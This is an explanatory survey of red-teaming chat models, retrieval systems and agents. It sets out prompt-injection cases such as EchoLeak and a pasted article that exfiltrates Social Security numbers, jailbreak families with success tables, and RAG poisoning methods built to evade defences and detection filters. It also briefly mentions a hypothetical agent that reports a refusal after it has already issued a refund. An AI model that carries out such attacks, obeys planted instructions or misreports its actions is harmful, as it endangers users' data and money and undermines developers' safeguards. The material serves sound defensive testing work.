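# Red-teaming chat models, retrieval-augmented systems and tool-using agents

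## What is being attacked when an AI system is red-teamed?

Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would, to find failures before others do. The name comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) instead traces the colour to the Soviet Union, the presumed enemy in American Cold War exercises, and *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) dates the US military's formal use of the term to the 1960s. The US National Security Agency brought the practice to computer security in the 1980s. According to Majumdar and colleagues, few people in AI had heard of it when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference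 DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that point.

Some people use "red-teaming" to mean testing an AI model on its own, mostly by trying to prompt it into producing harmful text. Others mean testing the whole product, including the databases, accounts and permissions around the model. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, takes the wider view, since most of the companies his security firm tests build applications around a model someone else trained. Majumdar and colleagues criticise current practice for focusing too much on the model alone. Under either definition, a tester has to know what text can reach the model and who wrote it.

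### What the model receives

A language model takes in one sequence of text, which software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and continues it. A chat window shows separate turns, but before each reply the application joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or records it has fetched into a single sequence.

Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, write this input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩:

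- **s** is the system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever built the application ("You answer questions about our products. Do not promise refunds.").
- **u** is the user's message.
- **d** is the data: retrieved documents, web pages, the results of tools, notes that the system saved in an earlier session (its memory), messages from other AI agents.

The model should follow the instructions in s and u and treat d only as material to read and report on. Where s and u conflict, s should win. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a car dealer's chatbot whose developer has authorised only the deals in a catalogue. A user tells the chatbot to ignore its previous instructions and sell a car for $1, and it should decline. OpenAI further divides s into its own system messages and its customers' developer messages, and ranks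 its own higher. Tool outputs and quoted text rank lowest, with "no authority by default". OpenAI calls this ordering the chain of command, and it remains central to the approach described in the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026).

"Inert" is slightly too strict, which makes the rule harder to apply. When a user asks a coding assistant to add a feature, OpenAI expects the assistant to respect the instructions in the project's README file, even though the file arrives as tool output. Similarly, a shop's help article may tell support staff to ask for the order number first, and the shop will want its assistant to do the same. A filter that deleted every imperative sentence from d would break this useful behaviour. The model has to identify which instructions in the data its user or developer would want it to follow.

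### Why the rule has no lock on it

Nothing in the input format makes the model keep to this division. In the simplest design, the application joins the prompt and the data into one string, and *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) points out that an adversary can then write instructions into the data field. Chat models improve on this with markers that label each stretch of text as system, user or tool. But *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) observes that a malicious tool result can imitate these markers because they are in the same token stream as everything else. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates delimiters, role labels and written warnings as good engineering practice but not a hard security boundary.

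The US standards institute NIST (2025) compares the flaw to SQL injection, an old attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately. A language model has no separate channel for data, so Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns against relying on the comparison. According to the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data inside a prompt.

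Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, locate the cause in the model's first step of computation. The model converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and uses the same conversion for every token whatever its source. The word "refund" in the developer's instructions and the word "refund" in a stranger's email produce identical numbers, with no tag to record where either came from. Pant and colleagues then ask how well any detector could recover the source from the model's representations alone. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

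error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie. It is 1 when they never overlap and 0 when they are identical. At 0 the detector does no better than a coin toss. At 0.9 it still errs 5% of the time, and an attacker who can keep trying will go looking for those cases.

The overlap is certain for single tokens, because instructions and data use the same vocabulary. Pant and colleagues assume, but do not prove, that it also exists in the model's later internal states, which also reflect position and context. So the theorem does not rule out that a well-trained model could learn to keep instructions and data apart.

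Measurements suggest that current models have not learned to identify the source of text by its role tags. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) put the same passages of neutral web text inside different role tags and trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal activity, which tag surrounded a passage. They ran the classifiers on a conversation about gardening that included the model's own private reasoning. With the correct tags in place, the reasoning passages scored 85% on average as "reasoning". With all the tags removed, the score was 83%. It was 85% again when the researchers put the entire conversation inside user tags, which should have marked every word as the user's, so the style of the text outweighed its tag. The gardening test used one fairly small model, but Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when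 text that read like a user's request was placed inside tool tags.

Training can still make a model much less likely to follow the wrong text, but it doesn't guarantee that the model won't, so testers have to measure how often it does. For a guarantee, Pant and colleagues look to architectures that process trusted and untrusted text separately, or to checks outside the model, such as a program that blocks any refund above a set amount, whatever the model outputs.

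### Terms for attacks and results

A system's attack surface is the set of places where an adversary can put something in or get something out. An entry point is one channel through which the adversary's text reaches the model, such as the message box, a stored document, a tool result or a memory entry.

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse, such as instructions for a weapon. In a direct prompt injection, the user's message overrides the developer's instructions. The $1 car is an example, since no safety training forbids selling cars cheaply and only the dealer's system prompt rules it out. The two categories overlap when a user overrides s to obtain forbidden content, and NIST classes jailbreaks as one kind of direct prompting attack. In an indirect prompt injection, which comes through d, someone plants instructions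 in content that the model will read while working, and the model follows them as if the user had given them. The user is usually innocent and often the victim. Zhan and colleagues credit the direct attack to Perez and Ribeiro in 2022 and the indirect one to Greshake and colleagues in 2023.

A test result also needs a threat model, which states who the attacker is, what they can read and write, what they know and what they want. In Damianakis and Psounis's threat model for attacks on agents, the attacker can place text in data the agent will read, but has no access to the model's internals, never sees the system prompt and does not know which defences are running. The attacker does know what the user has just asked for, learns after each attempt whether it worked, sees a transcript of what the agent did, and can try again up to a fixed limit. Damianakis and Psounis call these assumptions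 deliberately permissive. A real attacker rarely knows so much and risks detection with every failed attempt, so their figures show what can still be broken, not how often real attacks would succeed.

Testers usually report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks that a judge (a program, another model or a person) counts as successful. The rate means little unless it is clear whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. If testers attack each of 100 scenarios ten times, and exactly one attempt succeeds in 70 of them, the ASR is 70% by scenario and 7% by attempt.

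### One support assistant, built three times

Suppose an online shop builds a customer support assistant on a language model. At first the assistant only chats. Later the shop adds retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches a collection of help articles for each question and gives the model the best matches to answer from. Finally the shop turns the assistant into an agent, a model that can repeatedly call tools and read their results. The tools read the support mailbox, look up orders and issue refunds.

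| Version | Who can write to the model's input | What the system can output or change | Who suffers from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat only | The shop, through s; the customer, through u, including anything the customer pastes in | Text on the customer's screen | The customer, from bad advice; the shop, from promises it never authorised; outsiders, if a customer extracts help in harming them |
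| Chat with help collection | The same people, plus anyone who can add or edit a document: staff, suppliers whose manuals the shop imports, customers if the shop includes their reviews | Text, which can now repeat what the stored documents contain | The same people, plus customers who ask an ordinary question and get a planted answer, and anyone whose details are in the collection |
| Chat with help collection and tools | The same people, plus anyone who can email the shop or fill in part of an order, such as the delivery note | Text, which can now repeat emails and order records; refunds | The same people, plus customers whose emails and orders the assistant can open; the shop also loses money |

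Each rebuild keeps the system prompt and the message box and adds something to d, so the list of writers grows. In the chat-only assistant, d is empty. The help collection adds the documents that the search step ranks highest. The tools add mail and order records, and d keeps growing while the agent works because the results of its actions go back into its input. Someone attacking the final version can therefore use the message box, a help article or an email.

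Old entry points also become more dangerous, because the third column grows along with the second. A customer who talks the chat-only assistant into "granting" a refund gets only text on a screen, but the same message to the assistant with tools can move money. Similarly, malicious pasted text can at worst make a model without mailbox access write a poor summary, but it can make a model with access send out private data. OpenAI gives the example of a user who pastes in an article on productivity and asks for an email summarising it, without noticing that the last line tells the assistant to search the user's mail for Social Security numbers and forward them to a stranger.

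The attacker's position also changes. With the chat-only assistant, the outsider who writes to the model is nearly always the person at the keyboard, but in the rebuilt versions an attacker doesn't need to open the chat window. Bahmad (2026), in *Attack surfaces and the checkpoint flow*, imagines a team in the shop's position after its first rebuild. The team attacks its support bot thoroughly through the message box, scans the replies for leaked secrets, and finds no failures. An attacker with write access to the knowledge base then adds a document with a hidden instruction to reveal sensitive identifiers. When a customer asks an ordinary question, the search step retrieves the document and the model follows the hidden instruction. The risk to a given shop depends on who can write to the collection, as shown in the second column of the table. If only staff can edit it, the attacker needs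 a stolen account or an accomplice. If it includes customer reviews, anyone who can post a review can add text to it.

Few real products match one row exactly. In Van Tuyl's experience, companies usually deploy some version of a chatbot, sometimes with retrieval, sometimes with connections to email, ticketing systems or cloud services. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a user's own files and mail, combines features of more than one row. Bahmad recounts EchoLeak, a flaw in Copilot that Microsoft disclosed in June 2025. An attacker could email hidden instructions to a victim, Copilot would pull them in at its next retrieval, and private data would go to web addresses the attacker controlled, without the victim clicking anything. Copilot was retrieving documents, as in the middle row, but one of its collections was an inbox, which anyone with the address can write to, and its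 output could reach beyond the user's screen.

The shop could also choose a setup in between. It might let the assistant look up orders but not issue refunds, which removes the risk of losing money directly but not the risk of exposing customers' records. Or it might save resolved conversations as new help articles so that its staff don't have to write them. Customers' messages would then become part of the documents the assistant uses to answer other customers.

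## What does red-teaming a chat model look for?

When a system only chats, testers assume that the attacker is the user. The conversation is the only entry point, and the harm lies in the replies. The attacker can type anything, start again as often as the service allows and read every reply, but usually can't see the system prompt or the model's internals. For the shop's first assistant, the tester acts as a customer and tries to get it to produce text it shouldn't.

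Most tests look for harmful content. Llama Guard, Meta's filter for user prompts and model responses, uses 14 categories of such content, including violent crime, weapons of mass destruction, hate, self-harm, defamation, privacy violations and bad specialist advice.

Testers also try to make a model reveal its system prompt or training data. The shop's system prompt might contain the rules for approving refunds, which a fraudster could exploit. A model can also repeat passages it memorised in training. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, just by querying it. Some contained people's names and phone numbers.

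Biased and false statements fit the threat model less well, because the user often isn't attacking anyone. A customer who asks whether a heater is safe in a bathroom, for example, can be harmed by a wrong answer. Developers still test for these failures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 covers political even-handedness, social bias and election integrity alongside harmful requests.

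Some harm builds up over many turns without any single message looking alarming. To test for it, Anthropic's policy experts write a persona, an aim and tactics for a simulated user, which another Claude model plays. The tested model passes only if it behaves appropriately throughout the conversation. Since a model that refused everything would pass all of these tests, Anthropic also sends sensitive but legitimate requests. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of them when it ran without a system prompt.

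### How an automated test runs

People still write attacks by hand, but a program can try far more of them. A typical automated test goes like this:

1. The tester chooses a forbidden behaviour b, such as writing a false news story that accuses a real person of a crime.
2. An attacker model, which is a second language model working for the tester, receives b and writes a prompt t meant to bring it about.
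3. The program sends t to the target model and stores the reply.
4. A judge compares the reply with b and returns 1 if the reply carries out the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Some judges give a graded score, so that the attacker model can tell a near miss from a flat refusal.
5. The attacker model reads its prompt, the reply and the score, and writes a new version. The program repeats the cycle until an attack succeeds or the budget runs out.

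An ordinary model may refuse to write attacks, so Anthropic uses an attacker model without safeguards.

A loop like this tends to find one trick that works and then repeat it. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that guards against this by keeping a new prompt only if it scores better or differs enough from the others. The program starts with known attacks and varies their wording, sentence structure and context. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it found 47 confirmed vulnerabilities, while human experts with the same query budget found 12. Without the variety rule, the search narrowed to a few templates. The test categories included deliberate underperformance and misuse of tools, which are unusual for a chat test, so the advantage over human experts may not hold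 for ordinary jailbreaks.

### The main families of jailbreak

The best-known early method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), dates from 2023. Zou and colleagues added arbitrary tokens to the end of a forbidden request and used the model's gradients, the quantities that guide its training, to find token swaps that would make the model more likely to begin its reply by agreeing. Repeating this many times produces a suffix that looks like gibberish. The method needs access to the model's internals, but some suffixes built on open models also worked on closed ones. A filter that measures how improbable a text is can often catch these suffixes.

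PAIR, also from 2023, needs only the ability to send messages. It uses the loop described above almost unchanged, and often needed fewer than twenty queries. TAP, from the same year, turns the loop into a tree. The attacker model writes several variants at each step, and a second model discards any that have drifted off topic before they reach the target. The best remaining variants become the starting points for the next step.

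Other families differ in what they do to the request:

- Persuasion surrounds it with the kinds of argument that work on people, such as an appeal to authority.
- Obfuscation puts it in a form that the model can decode but that its safety training rarely covered, such as a cipher, computer code or a less common language.
- Multi-turn escalation starts with something harmless and moves towards the goal in small steps.
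- Image attacks place all or part of it in a picture, in the hope that the model's training to refuse typed requests does not extend to what it reads there.

By early 2024 there were many such methods, and their inventors had tested them on different lists of requests with different judges. That February, Mazeika and colleagues published a common benchmark, HarmBench, and used it to compare 18 attack methods, including GCG, PAIR and TAP. The benchmark has 510 forbidden behaviours, 110 of which involve images, and standard judges for deciding whether an attack worked.

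Researchers still use parts of HarmBench. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) compared their automated method with nine others on 200 HarmBench behaviours, targeting GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were leading models in 2024.

| Method | What it does | Success on GPT-4o | Success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a suffix | 12.5% | 3.0% |
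| PAIR | Refinement by an attacker model | 39.0% | 3.0% |
| PAP | Persuasion | 42.0% | 2.0% |
| CipherChat | Obfuscation with a cipher | 10.0% | 6.5% |
| Code Attack | Obfuscation with computer code | 70.5% | 39.5% |
| Bijection | Obfuscation with an invented code | 72.3% | 91.2% |
| ActorAttack | Multi-turn escalation | 84.5% | 66.5% |
| Best-of-N | Many random variations of one request | 88.7% | 78.0% |
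| J2 | Multi-turn attack by a jailbroken model | 97.5% | 60.5% |
| Jailbreak-Zero | Mass generation, then selection | 99.5% | 96.0% |

GCG, PAIR and persuasion rarely worked against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but teaching it an invented code succeeded nine times out of ten. A tester who had tried only the first three methods would have thought the model almost impossible to jailbreak.

The percentages are the share of behaviours for which at least one attempt worked, and an attacker may get many tries at each. Best-of-N used up to 10,000 tries. Jailbreak-Zero generated 1,000 prompts for each behaviour, tried them on two small open models, and sent the 30 most promising to the target. It counted a behaviour as broken if any of the 30 worked. Its 99.5% means that at least one prompt worked on GPT-4o for 199 of the 200 behaviours, but doesn't measure how many of the 6,000 prompts GPT-4o refused.

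The same experiments show how a defence can look stronger than it is. On a version of Llama 3 hardened against jailbreaks, GCG succeeded 2% of the time. Another established attack, which had broken every behaviour on the ordinary Llama 3, broke none on the hardened version, but Jailbreak-Zero still succeeded on 83%.

### From a list of examples to a policy

Hu and colleagues also criticise the benchmark format. No list of forbidden behaviours is complete, and extending one takes work every time a policy changes. If a developer trains a model to refuse the listed behaviours, a better score may reflect memorisation rather than a safer model.

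Hu and colleagues instead give the attacker model a policy, such as Llama Guard's definition of defamation, and let it look for any reply that violates it. The judge then checks whether the reply violates the policy, regardless of the request. Because the attacker can choose its own targets, it could achieve a high success rate by repeatedly exploiting one weakness, so they add three measures.

Coverage is the share of policies on which the attack works often enough to matter:

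coverage = (policies with a success rate above 10%) ÷ (all policies)

If the test uses several languages, each combination of policy and language counts separately. Near-copies of an earlier success don't count. In the main experiments, a prompt succeeds only if the judge finds all five of the target's replies to it unsafe, which is much stricter than requiring one success in 30 tries.

Diversity is the average number of distinct topics among 1,000 successful prompts for a policy. A program estimates it by grouping prompts with similar meanings.

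Fidelity measures how closely the attacks resemble what real people type. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a language model finds a text. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on real users' prompts and calculated, for each policy,

fidelity = (perplexity of real prompts) ÷ (perplexity of attack prompts)

and then took the average. At 1, the attacks are as predictable as real messages. At 0.5, their perplexity is twice as high.

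The three measures pull against each other, as tests on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, show:

| Attacker model | Policies covered, of 14 | Average success rate | Diversity | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special training | 9 | 21.1% | 196 | 0.475 |
| Trained on successful attacks | 13 | 56.2% | 182 | 0.433 |
| Trained on varied and realistic successful attacks | 12 | 48.4% | 321 | 0.506 |

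Training the attacker only for success more than doubled its success rate but made its attacks less varied and less like real messages. Selecting the training examples for variety and realism improved both, though the attacks covered one fewer policy. Hu and colleagues suggest choosing an attacker by purpose, favouring coverage to discover risks, variety to produce examples for safety training, and realism to estimate how often a product's real users will get a harmful reply.

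They also tested how well attacks work after a developer fixes the problems a red team has found. They trained the target to refuse the successful prompts, attacked it again, and repeated the process. After two rounds, the untrained attacker's success rate had fallen from 21.1% to 13.7%, a drop of about a third. The success rate of an attacker retrained after each round fell from 48.4% to 39.4%, a drop of only about a fifth. A developer who checks a fix by rerunning the old attacks will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works. The target was a small model, so the size of this effect on the strongest models is still unknown.

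### How well the strongest models of 2026 resist

Leading models usually don't give harmful help when someone asks for it directly. Anthropic sent Opus 5 single messages with clearly harmful requests, in 16 policy areas and seven languages, with its production filters switched off. The replies were harmless 96.34% of the time without a system prompt, and 98.54% of the time on the company's consumer site, where the system prompt includes safety instructions.

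Newer models don't always score better. Opus 5 scored slightly below its predecessors without a system prompt, mostly because it sometimes gave too much practical detail about illegal drugs and disordered eating. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Opus 5.5, reports another slight drop in September. In long conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations.

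The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures a model's resistance to determined attackers by the hours of expert work needed to get past its safeguards. Its testers look for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of malicious requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says they had found one for every system they had tested. The answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

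The effort needed to bypass safeguards had grown, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests for help with biological misuse. An expert bypassed the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known flaw. The second system took more than seven hours and a newly invented attack, and AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

That improvement was limited to certain systems and subjects. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies on AISI's results, put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. AISI found that capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097) in data from a public attack competition. It attributes the differences mainly to how much work companies put into their defences.

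Much of that work goes into filters around the model, usually smaller models that read the conversation and block or redirect it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two products built on the same underlying model. Mythos 5 is available to selected organisations and has some of its safeguards lifted. Fable 5 is available to anyone, and its filters detect requests on certain topics and pass them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found Mythos 5 far ahead of Opus 4.8 at skills such as turning software flaws into working attacks, while Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks. A red team would have to test Fable 5 to assess the filters, which are its main defence, and the underlying model to learn much about what it could do if they failed.

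The filters also catch harmless requests. Anthropic set them cautiously at the launch in June 2026 and reported that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the models released in November.

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Fable 5 shortly after its release, and that Anthropic denied this was a real jailbreak. Another technique prompted US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that both models were back by July 1, and that a new filter in Fable 5 blocked that technique in more than 99% of cases. A company can add a filter like this without retraining the model, but the 99% figure applies to one known technique.

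For Opus 5, Anthropic published details of how hard outsiders had tried. It gave contracted testers a set of hacking tasks and asked them to get past the safeguards:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours and completed one task, with prompts tailored to it. It found no new universal jailbreak.
- 10a Labs spent about 16 hours on manual attacks and also ran an automated attacker. Neither completed a task.
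- Gray Swan ran an automated attacker with 150 attempts at each task. None succeeded.

These results are strong compared with AISI's seven hours, but the tasks and testers differed, so the two aren't directly comparable. Failed attempts also give only an upper limit on the risk. If the 150 attempts were independent, a true success rate of 2% per attempt would still produce no successes about one time in 20. An attacker facing that rate would need 50 attempts on average.

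Anthropic says it has found no "critical severity" jailbreak for Opus 5, Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.1. A critical jailbreak must be easy to find and to turn into an attack, work across many tasks, and greatly increase what the attacker can do. The one task that Trajectory Labs completed didn't meet that standard.

AISI's work in 2026 gives reason to expect more jailbreaks. In February it announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI's testers later developed a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request they tried from OpenAI's set. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not confirm how well the final version held up.

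Breaking a well-filtered model can take an expert many hours in the areas its developer guards most closely, but none of these results shows that a model is unbreakable. AISI's 10-minute figure from 2025 is a better guide to how long an attack might take on subjects the filters don't cover.

### What a chat test leaves out

A chat test varies only the user's message, u, and leaves the data, d, empty, so it doesn't test how the model handles instructions in a help article or an email. An assistant that refuses to give a customer someone else's address may still follow a planted document that tells it to include addresses in its answers.

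Chat tests also leave out the model's actions. The judge sees only the reply, so if the shop's assistant writes "I'm sorry, I can't refund that order" after it has already called the refund tool, the judge will score the reply as a refusal. Anthropic's hacking tests go beyond chat for this reason. Their automated version runs each task in an isolated computing environment, where the attacker model may call the target up to 400 times, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal, such as encrypting the files in a folder.

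## How can a planted document change a retrieval system's answers?

Once the shop's assistant answers from help articles, someone who gets a false article into the collection can mislead customers. In this attack, called corpus poisoning, the attacker adds documents so that the system retrieves them and gives an answer the attacker chose. Most published poisoning attacks aim at a wrong answer, but attackers can also use planted text to block answers or extract private records, and they can plant entries in an agent's memory.

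### From help article to answer

A typical RAG system works in six steps:

1. **Splitting.** A program cuts each document into passages, often of a hundred words or so.
2. **Embedding.** A small model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about similar things get similar vectors.
3. **Ranking.** When a question arrives, the system turns it into a vector too, scores every passage by its similarity to the question, and keeps the k best. In most of the studies below, k is 5.
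4. **Reranking.** Some systems first fetch a longer list, perhaps 100 passages. A slower model, the reranker, then reads each one together with the question and picks the best k.
5. **Building the prompt.** The application puts the k passages into the model's input as data, alongside the system prompt and the question.
6. **Generation.** The model writes an answer from what it has been given.

An attacker has something to work on at every step, and a tester has something to look at:

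| Step | What an attacker can do | What a tester can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting | Keep the false claim and the words that match the question in one passage; hide text that the program extracts but a human reader doesn't see | The stored passages, with the source and author of each |
| Embedding and ranking | Word the passage so that its vector lies close to the question's | The score and rank of each planted passage, and the lowest score that made the top k |
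| Reranking | Adjust the wording, or even single characters, to raise the reranker's score | Each passage's rank before and after |
| Building the prompt | Take up several of the k places | The exact text sent to the model |
| Generation | Make the false claim more convincing than the true one | The answer with and without the planted passage |

### The two conditions

A planted document has to pass two hurdles. It must enter the top k results, and the model must then give the attacker's answer instead of the correct one. For a single planted document:

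P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(target answer given retrieved)

This assumes that the model gives the attacker's answer only when the planted document is in its context. A tester can check this by asking the same questions before planting anything.

Suppose a customer asks how long they have to return a heater, and k = 3. An attacker has written two false articles, A and B. The similarity scores below are made up.

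| Passage | Similarity to the question |
|---|---|
| Returns policy | 0.82 |
| How refunds work | 0.74 |
| Planted article A | 0.71 |
| Heater warranty | 0.69 |
| Planted article B | 0.66 |

If the attacker plants only A, it ranks third and pushes out the warranty article. B planted alone ranks fourth, so the model doesn't receive it. But if the shop later raises k to 4 to give customers fuller answers, the model receives B without any change to B's text.

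Now suppose a tester writes articles in each style for 100 different questions:

| Style | Retrieved | Target answer when retrieved | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 of 100 | 36 of 90 (40%) | 36% |
| B | 40 of 100 | 36 of 40 (90%) | 36% |

The search step rarely keeps out style A documents, so the shop depends on the model to favor the true articles. With style B, the model nearly always repeats the planted document once it is retrieved, so the search step provides almost all the protection. A new embedding model or a larger k could therefore raise style B's success rate towards 90%. A tester who logs only the final answers will miss this difference, because both attacks appear equally effective there.

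### PoisonedRAG

The best-known attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, which Zou, Geng and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The attacker picks a question and a wrong answer, then adds five documents targeting that question to the collection. The attacker can't change the user's question, the search software or the model.

Each document has two parts, one for each condition. A language model writes a short text that supports the wrong answer, and the attacker puts other text in front of it to help the document rank well. In the black-box version, where the attacker knows nothing about the retriever (the embedding and ranking software), the added text is the question itself. In the white-box version, the attacker uses the retriever's gradients to find words that raise the similarity score.

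The collection for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, contains about 2.7 million passages, and the one for HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, contains about 5.2 million. Five documents are a tiny fraction of either, but PoisonedRAG's original paper reports 97% success, according to *SilentRetrieval* (Qian, 2026). In *Divide and Doubt*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on the full HotpotQA collection with three small open models and got 89% to 91%.

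These results are less surprising than the size of the collection suggests, because the model receives only five of its millions of passages. The attacker has planted five, so in the worst case every passage in the prompt supports the wrong answer.

In *ShieldRAG*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a mixture of three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B with different numbers of planted documents. On HotpotQA, the attacks succeeded 33% of the time with one planted document and 88% of the time with five. On Natural Questions, the same increase in documents raised the success rate from 22% to 64%.

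A stronger model may also make better use of true passages when it gets some. Wei and colleagues found that PoisonedRAG succeeded against GPT-4o on 88% to 98% of questions, depending on the question set, when the prompt contained five passages. In *GuardRAG*, Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o ten passages, at least half of them not planted, and the success rate fell to between 23% and 40%. The older Llama 2 13B, given the same ten passages, still gave the attacker's answer 77% to 87% of the time. The two studies used different judges, so the extra passages may not explain the whole difference for GPT-4o.

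### Making do with one document

Planting five documents for each question is conspicuous, and an attacker may get only one chance to write to the collection. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the false answer as news. The planted document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, then names several institutions that supposedly endorse the new answer. In the paper's example, which asks who played Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film of *Sense and Sensibility*, the document acknowledges that older cast lists name Greg Wise but cites newly catalogued studio contracts that give the role to Hugh Grant.

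Along with the planted document, the model will probably receive passages with the true answer. The story gives it a reason to treat those passages as out of date, which a bare false claim does not. Across three question sets and four small models, ToxicRAG succeeded 61% to 91% of the time. PoisonedRAG, limited to one document, succeeded 22% to 46% of the time, even though its documents usually ranked higher.

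The test collections, however, were very small. For Natural Questions, Lu and colleagues indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and added 100 planted ones, one for each question. Nearly half the collection was therefore planted, and almost any search would return a planted passage. Success was highest there, at 86% to 91%. It was 74% to 80% on HotpotQA, where a third of the passages were planted, and 61% to 63% on MS MARCO, where about 1% were. The question sets differ in other ways too, but the high figures are better evidence that the story persuades a model than that a search would find the document in a large collection.

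SilentRetrieval uses larger collections and measures the two conditions separately. Qian starts with the genuine passage that ranks first for a question and changes a few words at a time, using the retriever's gradients to keep the passage close to the question. A language model then adds a sentence containing the false claim in the style of the passage. The word changes matter because the added sentence changes the vector of the whole passage. When Qian added the claim without changing the words first, the passage stayed in the top ten for only 38.2% of questions, compared with 84.6% when the words were changed first.

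On a Natural Questions collection of 361,000 passages, the planted passage was among the five given to the model for 76.8% of questions, and the model gave the false answer for 57.5% of all questions. The ratio suggests that the model adopted the false claim about three quarters of the time when it saw the passage. The success rate dropped from 59.8% in a collection of 100,000 passages to 41.5% in one of 21 million. The top-ten retrieval rate fell less, from 86.4% to 74.2%, so a larger collection seems to reduce both the chance that the planted passage is retrieved and the chance that the model adopts its claim. It has more passages that can outrank the planted one, and probably better true passages that contradict it.

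Qian also made the passages hard to spot. Their average perplexity was 32.4, against 28.4 for genuine passages and 412.6 for PoisonedRAG's. A simple perplexity filter caught 8.7% of Qian's passages. Ten people with experience in language research flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 7.3% of genuine passages and 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's. The attack requires access to a retriever's internals, but passages built for one retriever worked on others 39.3% of the time on average.

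### Spreading the lie across several documents

Several defences detect planted documents by looking for texts that resemble one another, since five texts written to support the same claim tend to have similar vectors. Chen and colleagues designed an attack to evade these defences. Four of its five documents support the false answer, each in a different style and with a different line of argument. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the true answer, without naming that answer, and then reports that a later check supports the false one.

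They tested it on the full Natural Questions and HotpotQA collections, with 100 questions from each. An attack counted as successful only if the reply contained the false answer and not the true one. These are the black-box results on HotpotQA, averaged over three models:

| System | PoisonedRAG | Distributed false evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| TrustRAG (removes clusters of similar passages) | 2.3% | 29.0% |
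| SeCon-RAG (clusters passages and checks for conflicts) | 2.3% | 26.3% |
| RAGuard, the 2025 filter by Cheng and colleagues (removes odd text and suspiciously close matches) | 5.7% | 63.7% |
| RAGDefender (groups similar passages) | 92.0% | 91.0% |

The new attack is no better than the old one against an undefended system. But a team that tested TrustRAG only with PoisonedRAG would think it had nearly solved the problem. Chen and colleagues confirmed that variety made the difference. When they removed their limits on shared wording, the new attack's average success against TrustRAG and SeCon-RAG fell from 43.6% to 26.5%, while its success against the undefended system hardly changed.

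### How far rerankers help

Many real systems have a reranker, but most early attack papers left it out. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) added one in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, after training it on 1,000 examples that contained no attacks. The retriever fetched 100 passages and the reranker chose five. The results below are for 500 Natural Questions queries, with five planted documents per query and Llama 3 8B as the model.

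| Attack | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to give the false answer | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| CorruptRAG-AS, a fixed template that calls the true answer outdated | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK, the same idea in a language model's wording | 85.0% | 27.2% |
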